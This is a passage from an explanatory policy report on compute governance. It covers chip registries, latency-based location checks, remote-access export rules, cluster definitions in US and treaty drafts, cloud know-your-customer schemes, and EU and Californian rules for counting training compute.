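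A chip registry would make such diversion easier to detect. It would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and sellers would have to update the entry whenever a chip changed hands. Inspectors could then compare the list with what they found on site, and they would not have to check every chip. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is roughly:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

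If an owner of 10,000 chips has secretly moved 200 of them, inspectors who check 150 at random have about a 95% chance of noticing. This works only if the owner can't bring chips back, or borrow others, before the inspectors arrive.

### Location verification

A government could also check a chip's location remotely, by measuring how fast it replies to a message:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
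2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.

No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

A signal in fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, even if the processing took no time. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the key prevents another machine from answering instead, as long as nobody copies the key.

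The method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. A slow answer may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network, so a failed check justifies only further investigation. Timing the chip's answers to several servers narrows down its location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the research group CSET that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Hong Kong, but not to tell neighboring buildings apart, and it is not always enough to distinguish Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian datacenter hub across the strait.

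Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that works partly this way. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and combines signal delay with operating data from the servers. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia said on November 30 it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia gave no start date, and the number of chips covered is still small compared with the hundreds of thousands in Meta's Prometheus supercluster alone.

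The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require covered chips abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that could show whether someone had illegally diverted them. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including location checks and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" need not mean random or unannounced. The objection is sound because an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it, and the detection formula then no longer applies.

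According to Faisal, congressional leaders had agreed by December 4 to attach the act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Two other bills were to go with it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

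### Use and ownership

Even a perfect registry would show only how much computing power exists, who owns it and roughly where it is. The same chip can train a model, answer users' questions or simulate the weather. If Company A trained on its chips for 60 days and then used them to serve customers for years, its registry entries would not change.

A regulator can count chips to learn who is able to carry out a large training run, but has to ask the developer or the datacenter operator whether one is under way. Data on how hard the chips are working could give some clues, but reinforcement learning makes them less reliable, because generating attempts at tasks is much the same work as answering users.

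A registry would also list half of Company A's chips, the 20,000 it rents, under the cloud provider's name, because the provider owns them. Chinese companies legally got around export controls in the same way, by renting chips abroad that they could not have imported. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's latest rule is meant to prevent this.

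The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in datacenters that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) puts the limit for remote access at 12 million points of processing performance and says that datacenters already above it have until February 17, 2027.

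That limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. To apply it, officials need to know what a datacenter contains, who its customers are and who owns those customers, so the chip rule also depends on information about the datacenter and the company. The rule must also count a company's chips across all the datacenters it uses. If officials looked at each datacenter separately, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unrelated datacenters and stay below the limit at every one. At 40% utilisation, those 7,000 chips would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days, which is above the EU's threshold.

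Decentralised training is even harder to regulate with a chip rule. A law that tracked every advanced chip would cover the ones used to train Covenant-72B, while a law that applied only to owners of 1,000 or more chips would miss them. Neither law would show that the chips were all training the same model.

### Privacy, cost and resale

Tracking could expose business secrets, since an operator's chip locations and usage patterns reveal a lot about its plans and customers. How much it exposes depends on the method. The timing check described above needs only the chip's identity and the delay, and its poor accuracy gives the operator some protection. Fleet Intelligence collects more, because customers also use it to monitor performance. Nvidia's commercial demands go further than either. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that neoclouds must now give Nvidia lists of their customers before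 it allocates them any chips.

Location checks also raise security concerns. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20 chip, meaning hidden ways to track or control it remotely. Nvidia denied building any. A location check works without any ability to switch a chip off, so a law could require only the check. But the check adds a channel that attackers could try to exploit, and a cautious foreign buyer might prefer a chip without it.

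The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia already runs on a large number of chips, is better evidence of feasibility than a private remark, but its use does not show that it would withstand a determined smuggler. The committee's text also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the act becomes law.

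Opponents also fear that tracking would reduce American companies' exports. Three makers of location technology argued in a letter to congressional leaders that reliable checks would instead speed up export approvals and increase sales. According to Sputnik, the companies acknowledged in the letter that they would benefit from the law.

Resale complicates a chip registry because chips outlast their first owners. Requiring paperwork for every sale would lower the value of used chips and burden the universities and small companies that buy them, but the registry would soon be out of date if it ignored resale. A fixed performance threshold makes this problem worse over time because it continues to cover chips long after they have stopped being remarkable. The A100, for example, dates from 2020 and scores above 4,800.

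Regulators could raise the threshold as chips improve, but old chips remain useful in large numbers. A little over three A100s equal one H100 in processing performance. Regulators could instead exempt small holdings and require registration only from owners of large groups of chips. That would spare most second-hand buyers, but regulators would have to decide which chips belong to the same group.

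## Does a rule for clusters or datacenters still work when one run uses many of them?

A law needs a definition of a cluster to decide which chips belong to the same group. The main American and international drafts define a cluster by location, link speed and total computing speed. These definitions still work for duties tied to a place, such as guarding a building or switching off its machines. They are much less useful for finding large training runs, because a run can pass a compute threshold while each of its sites stays below the cluster threshold.

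### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's 2023 order had one trigger for models and another for clusters. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Commerce Department to require a report from any company, person or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. The report had to give the cluster's location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it met all of these conditions:

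- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
- They had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

Under the location condition, machines in two datacenters can never count as one cluster, so no single cluster can include all the machines in a multi-site training run. The condition also leaves unclear whether a campus of linked buildings, such as Meta's Prometheus, is one datacenter or several. Emissions law answers a similar question for factories by testing whether the buildings are adjacent.

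"Transitively" means machines can count as connected through other machines. If A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even if no cable joins them directly. Few large clusters would qualify without this word, because nobody wires every machine directly to every other. The clause doesn't specify whether 100 gigabits per second is the speed of each link or the total between two machines.

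The capacity condition uses peak speed, so an official can calculate capacity from the number and type of chips without knowing how heavily they are used. But the clause doesn't specify how many bits each number in the calculations has. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit ones, so the threshold is about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,000 at 8 bits. Export controls avoid this ambiguity by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits.

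### A run above one threshold, with every site below the other

Suppose a developer wants to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) with chips that peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and run at 40% utilisation. By the hardware formula for training compute, the developer needs 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶), or about 29,000 chips. If the chips are split evenly over four sites, each site has about 7,200. The Order's cluster threshold was near 100,000 such chips. Slightly more training would take the run over the Order's model threshold, but each site would have only about 7% of the capacity that made a cluster reportable.

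Splitting the run is only part of the reason, because all 29,000 chips would still fall well short of 100,000 if they were in one building. The model threshold counts total operations and the cluster threshold counts operations per second, so a smaller cluster can reach the same total by running for longer. A cluster exactly at the Order's threshold would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation, so the cluster rule in effect covered those who could finish such a run within about a month.

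Splitting matters more for the largest developers. Under that provision, an owner of 120,000 of these chips would have had to report them as a cluster if they were all in one datacenter, but not if they were split evenly between two datacenters, however fast the link between them.

An American developer of the 29,000-chip model would still have had to report the model itself, because that requirement depended only on training compute. The Order also called for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs, but its interim test covered only models that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and were trained on a cluster meeting all of the conditions above. A foreign customer could therefore have trained the 29,000-chip model without triggering such a report, whether it used one building or four.

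Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* warned early on that advances in distributed training might let developers train frontier models without triggering the cluster rules. Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department change its definition of a cluster, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Duties on cluster operators in SB 1047

California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), copied the Order's speed and capacity figures but dropped the words "single datacenter", so two buildings joined by very fast fibre could have counted as one cluster. Sites used for low-communication training would still have been separate clusters if their only connections were as slow as Google's and Core Automation's, which carried at most 25 gigabits per second.

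The bill went further than the Order in what it demanded. The Order wanted owners to report that a cluster existed, while SB 1047 would have made operators check the people using it. Its duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", meaning one above the bill's compute and cost thresholds or a sufficiently large fine-tune of such a model. The operator would have had to:

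- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat the assessment, and confirm the customer's details, before each further use on that scale
- log the internet addresses and times of access, and keep records of its checks for seven years
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

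A California Assembly analysis called these "know your customer" requirements, a term from banking. The fines were small for this industry, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

The phrase "sufficient to train a covered model" would have been ambiguous because the bill gave no time limit. A site with 7,200 chips performs a quarter of the necessary operations in 100 days and all of them in 400. An operator could have argued that its share of a four-site run was too small to count. A regulator could have replied that almost any large rental is sufficient if the customer keeps it long enough. Setting a period, such as a year, would have settled whether a single operator's rental was sufficient, but the bill still would not have counted the four operators' shares together.

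### A much lower line

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce those limits, governments would have to place every group of chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility.

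The treaty counts chips as one cluster under much looser conditions than the American texts do. Chips qualify if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on something together. The last condition covers multi-site training at any link speed or distance.

| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
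|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One datacenter | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| Connection | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 100 gigabits per second | Same place, over 25 gigabits per second, or joint work |
| Size | About 100,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s | More than 16 H100s, by speed or memory |
| Duty-holder | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | Operator | National government |
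| Main duty | Report location and capacity | Check customers, keep records, be able to shut down | Declare, register and monitor |
| Site with 7,200 chips | Not covered | Not covered unless fast links join it to far more chips | Covered |

Officials would find "joint work" hard to observe, because establishing what two groups of chips are doing is harder than measuring a cable. This matters less because the threshold is low. A site with 7,200 chips has about 450 times the threshold, so it goes on the register even if nobody knows about the other three sites. Each government would have 120 days to submit a register listing the location, type, number and connections of the chips in its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and would update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The draft forbids governments to break up or reassign groups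 of chips to escape registration.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a group that small is slow. On their assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They also wanted to spare hobbyists, and 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. The threshold would still catch many harmless users. A university department could easily cross it with three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building. Owners of small groups might have to move their chips into a larger datacenter and use them remotely. That would be a heavy burden under a law that only requires developers to publish safety plans. It is easier to justify in a treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, because a single missed project could defeat the treaty's purpose.

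Lowering the size threshold also makes enforcement harder, because smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The four sites in the example are just below the size they consider fairly easy to find.

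Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that cluster thresholds alone can leave large training runs undetected. Among other remedies, Rahman proposes registering clusters based on memory as well as speed.

### Making the cloud provider responsible

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider knows things that a registry cannot show, such as who is using the chips and for how long. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make use of this. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

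1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, at first near the amount used to train models such as GPT-4.
2. The provider converts the chip-hours on each customer's bill into operations and keeps a running total, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider verifies its registration, directors, owners and stated purpose.
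4. The provider reports customers that fit a government list of high-risk profiles, and cuts off those that have not passed the checks.

The count is in total operations, so it matches a compute threshold for models better than the Order's measure of speed did. It also needs little new data, because providers already track chip-hours for billing. It would affect few customers, since orders this large usually involve negotiations with a sales team.

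A government has more control over AI chips that are rented out than over chips that are sold. It can't easily recall a chip after export, but Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a provider can restrict or shut off access at any stage.

A customer's bill is still an imperfect measure of its training compute. Egan and Heim note that developers run many experiments, so total compute can be two to four times what the final training run used. A customer whose final run took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP might be billed for up to 1.2 × 10²⁶. Serving users also adds to the total. The provider usually can't look at the customer's code or data, and some providers sell "confidential computing" services designed to make that technically impossible.

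The arrangement of the chips and the pattern of their use offer some clues about what the chips are doing. Some of these clues remain in multi-site training, because the machines within each site still exchange large amounts of data. A provider might well recognise that 7,200 chips are training something, but it would have much more trouble telling whether they are training a whole model or a quarter of one.

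The scheme also has a gap wherever developers own their chips. Company A, from the earlier example, rents two of its four sites and owns the others, so no outside provider could check half of its training. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might have to monitor and record their own computing in the same way. The regulator would then rely on records from the company it is trying to check.

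A cloud provider's customer may be a reseller, a smaller firm that rents the provider's chips to the developer. Executive Order 14110 sought to address this by requiring foreign resellers to report their customers' large training runs to the American provider, which would pass the reports to the government.

### Why no provider can calculate the total alone

Suppose the developer in the 29,000-chip example rents its four sites from four unrelated providers. Each provider supplies 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold, which would not trigger even a warning set at 50%. All four could keep accurate records and follow the rules, and none would have a reason to report the customer for how much compute it used.

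Egan and Heim anticipated this form of structuring. A provider can look for one customer behind several of its own accounts, and many probably already do so to enforce their terms of service, but it can't see accounts at other companies. Egan and Heim were somewhat reassured by developers' preference for one large, tightly connected cluster. That was reasonable in 2023, but low-communication training methods have since weakened the technical basis for that preference.

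Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other about their customers. Cybersecurity offers a partial precedent, since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Egan and Heim recommend similar guidance for computing, or protection written into law.

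Private set intersection could limit what providers reveal by letting two companies compare encrypted customer lists and learn only which names appear on both. They would then have to disclose how much each shared customer had used to calculate a total. The comparison fails if the developer rents through a different shell company each time, so providers need to match the people who ultimately own or control their customers as well as the names on the contracts.

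The other option is to send the figures to a government office, which avoids exchanges between competitors. The office would need reports on customers well below the threshold for a model:

reporting line = model threshold ÷ number of providers

If a developer divides 10²⁶ FLOP among four providers, at least one of them must supply 2.5 × 10²⁵ or more. A reporting line at that level guarantees at least one report, and the office can then ask other providers about the same customer. For ten providers, the line would have to be 10²⁵, or about 2,900 of the example's chips running for 100 days. Lowering the line brings in more customers who are doing nothing unusual. No line works for every possible number of providers, but splitting also makes training harder for developers, who have to negotiate more contracts and coordinate more sites, and may end up with somewhat worse models.

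### American rules on customer checks

The United States has come close to requiring general customer checks but has not adopted them. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have had to report any transaction they knew of, or knew to be highly probable, that could result in a foreign person training a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

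The proposal carried out parts of two executive orders, one from the end of President Trump's first term and Executive Order 14110. Executive Order 14110 had called for the reports on training, so revoking it removed their original basis. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed, not finalised. In spring 2026, Issues' *Closing the Remote Access Loop* reported that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share that information with the government.

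That article, by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues for mandatory checks and gives an example of what happens without them. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used A100 and H100 chips remotely through Amazon's cloud service. This became known only when Reuters journalists reviewed Chinese procurement documents. The article also answers the objection that customer checks amount to surveillance, explaining that providers would collect and share identifying information about their customers, as banks do, without giving the government access to what customers store or run.

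The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips used through the cloud. By spring 2026 it had passed the House and was before the Senate. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would instead let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports could reveal some cases but would not produce reliable totals, because a provider hosting only a quarter of a run may see nothing suspicious.

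The binding rule is the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, which effectively makes providers check who owns their large customers. It does not require a general count of training compute. If Company A is American and has no parent in a restricted country, its provider can rent it two sites without asking how the other two are used.

### What site rules are still good for

The weaknesses of a site rule matter most when it substitutes for measuring the training run. Some duties belong to a site regardless of the run, and electricity is the clearest case. The White House's 2025 order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* defines a datacenter project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 29,000 chips would draw about 40 megawatts at one site or 10 at each of four. A developer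 that splits them up to stay under a power limit also reduces the strain on any one local grid, which is the problem the limit addresses, but the risks from the finished model stay much the same.

Splitting a DiLoCo run across four sites makes the model harder to secure physically, because each site holds a full copy and a thief needs to reach only the worst-guarded one. A security rule that applied only to clusters of 100,000 chips would cover none of these sites if each had fewer chips than that. It would make more sense to apply the rule to any site that holds the parameters of a covered model, however few chips it has.

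Inspections also have to take place at particular sites, where inspectors can check chips against a register and see which cables leave the building. If they find 7,200 chips and a dedicated link to three similar sites, they have good reason to ask the developer about a larger run. They would have many sites to visit, but not an impossible number. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacenters worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, only a minority of which held AI chips. That figure dates from 2023, before much of the current building boom. The treaty draft would keep the number manageable by letting its technical body order governments to move their chips into fewer facilities.

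An operator can also switch machines off, which makes it a useful duty-holder in an emergency. But shutting one site may not stop a run. Decoupled DiLoCo, for instance, can continue training when a group of chips fails. If officials closed one of the four sites halfway through the 100-day run, the other three could finish the remaining computing in about 67 days instead of 50, and each would still have a copy of the model. Officials would have to reach all four operators at about the same time, or order the developer to stop, to halt the run.

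## What counts as one training run, and how is its compute added up?

A rule attached to the training run avoids the problem of divided sites, because the compute in a run doesn't depend on where the chips are. With several sites, the hardware formula becomes a sum:

training compute ≈ Σ (chips at a site × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time)

A developer with 29,000 chips in one building performs 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If it spreads the chips over ten buildings, each group of 2,900 performs 10²⁵ FLOP and the total is still 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimated that extra sites carry a performance penalty, so a developer just below a threshold might even cross it by splitting the run, because it would need more compute to make up for the penalty.

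Deciding which computing belongs to the run is harder. A finished model usually comes from many jobs, including some that failed, some that produced data for other jobs and some that continued after release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), which explain how it interprets the AI Act, give the most detailed official answer.

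### The general rule in Europe

The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. The European Commission (2025) says providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It chose this general rule over an exhaustive list because training methods change too quickly. The Act uses "provider" to mean anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name.

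Providers need not count compute used to test the model, to do research that contributes only knowledge, or to repeat calculations to save memory. Unlike export controls, the guidelines give every operation equal weight, whatever its numerical precision.

The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be acceptable even if the provider actually used 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly more than the threshold.

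The Commission uses a narrower count for the separate question of whether a model is "general-purpose" at all, where its indicative threshold is 10²³ FLOP. This count includes only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters, so the same model can have two official totals.

The European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not law. The Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The important change in 2026 was to enforcement, not the counting rules. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

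### Restarted and abandoned runs

Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If the system crashes, they restart from the last checkpoint. The work done before that checkpoint survives in the final model, but the work done between the checkpoint and the crash is lost.

The Commission's annex on compute doesn't mention restarts. Under its general rule, a provider need not count the work lost in a crash, because that work contributed nothing to the model's capabilities. But a provider that estimates compute by multiplying chips by time will include the lost hours unless it subtracts them, while one that multiplies parameters by tokens will probably leave them out. For occasional crashes, the difference is well within the 30% tolerance.

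An abandoned branch can use much more compute. A developer might train for several weeks, dislike the results, return to an old checkpoint and continue with different data. The annex doesn't explicitly cover this case either, but it excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". An abandoned branch fits that description as long as the developer doesn't reuse its parameters or outputs.

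Leaving such branches out makes sense, because otherwise two identical models could have a different legal status just because one developer had made more mistakes. But the exclusion also makes the total harder to check. A cloud provider's bill shows all the chip-hours, while only the developer's records show which of them went to discarded branches, and a developer near a threshold has a reason to describe useful work as a failed experiment.

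SB 53 addresses part of this problem by counting the compute a developer intends to use. Its definition of a frontier developer, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, includes anyone who has begun training and intends to use enough compute to exceed the threshold. A developer that plans a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations is therefore covered from the first day of training. The definition does not specify whether the developer stays covered if it abandons the run after 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

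### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Producing it takes only the prediction step, so it costs about two operations per parameter for each token instead of the six needed for training:

generation compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated

A 200-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate 50 trillion tokens, and the developer might keep only the best tenth of that text.

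The Commission counts all of it, including the discarded nine-tenths, because the developer had to generate everything to select the best. It makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. As a result, a developer can take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP off its total by publishing its synthetic dataset, without changing the model.

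The rule for private data isn't limited to data the provider made itself, so it appears to cover datasets bought from other companies. A provider that buys a dataset may not know how much text the seller discarded.

Distillation leaves a larger gap, because when a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the Commission excludes the compute that trained the large model. For example, a company could have an unreleased model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It could use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private training data with that model and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a smaller model on the data. The smaller model's total would be 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold, although the larger model's training compute was twenty times that threshold.

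New York's frontier-AI law, the RAISE Act, originally covered distilled models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that amendments in March 2026 dropped this coverage in favour of the wording in California's SB 53. That law's definition of a frontier model mentions neither distillation nor synthetic data.

### Reinforcement learning

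The position is reversed for reinforcement learning, which SB 53 names and the Commission's annex doesn't. The Commission's other rules still settle most of the question:

- The operations that update the parameters count, because they directly change the model.
- The model's practice attempts are private data on which it then trains, so the rule for synthetic data would include the compute used to generate them, even for attempts the developer discards.
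- Training a separate "reward model" to score the attempts doesn't count, because the Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models.

It is less clear whether to count the compute used to score millions of attempts with the reward model. The scoring contributes to the final model's capabilities, which suggests that it counts, and the exclusion for auxiliary models covers only their training.

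Generating the attempts can take more compute than everything else in the reinforcement learning phase. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run used four times as much compute on attempts as on updates. At that ratio, counting only the updates would put a phase that used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 0.3 × 10²⁵.

SB 53 includes computing for "reinforcement learning" but doesn't specify whether that covers both generating the model's attempts and updating the model on them. The natural reading includes both, because the updates depend on the attempts, but a developer close to the compute threshold would have reason to argue that only the updates count.

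### Averaging separately trained models

Developers sometimes train several versions of a model and average their parameters. The Commission counts the compute behind all the versions that go into the average. If two models were trained independently with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, the merged model's total compute would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Suppose three versions of a model share a pretraining run of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each then receives another 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. Adding up their individual totals gives 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but this counts the shared pretraining three times. The chips performed only 10²⁶ operations. The Commission gives no example of this kind, but a rule about compute that contributed to a model should count each operation once.

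How a law treats averaging is crucial for multi-site training, because DiLoCo works by repeatedly averaging separately trained copies of a model. If a law counted each site's copy as its own run, a developer with four sites could report four runs of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas the European rule counts them as one run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Training after release

Under European law, the compute a provider uses to train a model after releasing it still counts toward the model's total. The Commission considers that a model begins at the start of its large pretraining run and includes all later development by the same provider or on its behalf. Further training by another company follows different rules. Providers below the threshold must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists. If a company releases a model at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and continues to train it at 2 × 10²² FLOP a day, the model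 will reach the threshold after 100 days.

Recital 111 of the Act, which explains the threshold, refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment". A provider could therefore argue that training after deployment does not count towards the threshold, although the Commission's instruction to monitor the whole lifecycle suggests that it does.

If every later version counts as the same model, it is also unclear whether to add together the compute of versions developed side by side. A company might pretrain a model on 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then make three products from it, for coding, medicine and law, using another 2 × 10²⁴ on each. Each product has used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including pretraining, but the whole family has used 1.2 × 10²⁵. The general rule supports counting each product separately, because training the legal version adds nothing to the coding version's capabilities, whereas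 the Commission's broad idea of a single model supports adding them together.

Answering users' questions doesn't change the model's parameters, so it normally adds nothing to the training compute total. But if the provider later trains on those answers, they become private synthetic data. Read literally, the rule would then count the compute that produced them, even though the provider would have used it to serve customers anyway.

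### One project with three totals

The counting rule can determine whether a project crosses a threshold. Consider a developer that uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate private synthetic data. It also abandons a branch after using 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on it. The table gives the totals in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, so California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is 10.

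| Activity | Training stages only | European rule | All work on the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Private synthetic data | Not counted | 2 | 2 |
| Abandoned branch | Not counted | Not counted | 1 |
| **Total** | **8.5** | **10.5** | **11.5** |

All three totals are far above the EU's threshold, so the dispute would make no difference there. In California, it would determine whether SB 53 applies. The first column follows the law's wording most closely, since the definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A regulator could answer that the developer generated the data solely for the training run, so the compute used to generate it is part of the computing power used to train the model.

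Even with an agreed rule, it would be uncertain whether a project this close to the threshold had crossed it. With a tolerance of 30%, a developer could honestly estimate 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a project that used 10.5 × 10²⁵. California could remove some of this doubt by stating which activities count and how accurate an estimate has to be.

The largest total in the table is about 35% above the smallest, so the choice of rule matters only within a fairly narrow range. For projects with the same mix of activities, that range is 7.4 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP for the training stages alone. A much larger run is covered under all three rules, and a much smaller one under none.

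### The European presumption and its rebuttal

In Europe, crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the provider can contest. The AI Act's heavier duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The procedure works as follows:

1. The provider estimates the total before it starts the large pretraining run.
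2. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and the method behind it.
3. The provider may argue in the notification that this model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risk. It can use test results or forecasts of them, along with details such as the model's size and training data.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.

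The provider has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can't rely on safety measures, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risk and needs continued assessment. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

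The comparison with "the most advanced models" means that the standard rises over time. The developer of a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a better chance of rebutting the presumption in 2026 than it would have had when the Act passed in 2024. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. This would count against the developer in the table, whose total is ten times the European threshold.

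In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expected the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. Regulators have limited staff and can't test every general-purpose model, so they need a definite cutoff to decide which ones to examine. Caputo also warned that this cutoff might not capture where newer models' abilities come from, because "reasoning" models improve partly by computing for longer when they answer a question.

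### Does training compute still track the risk?

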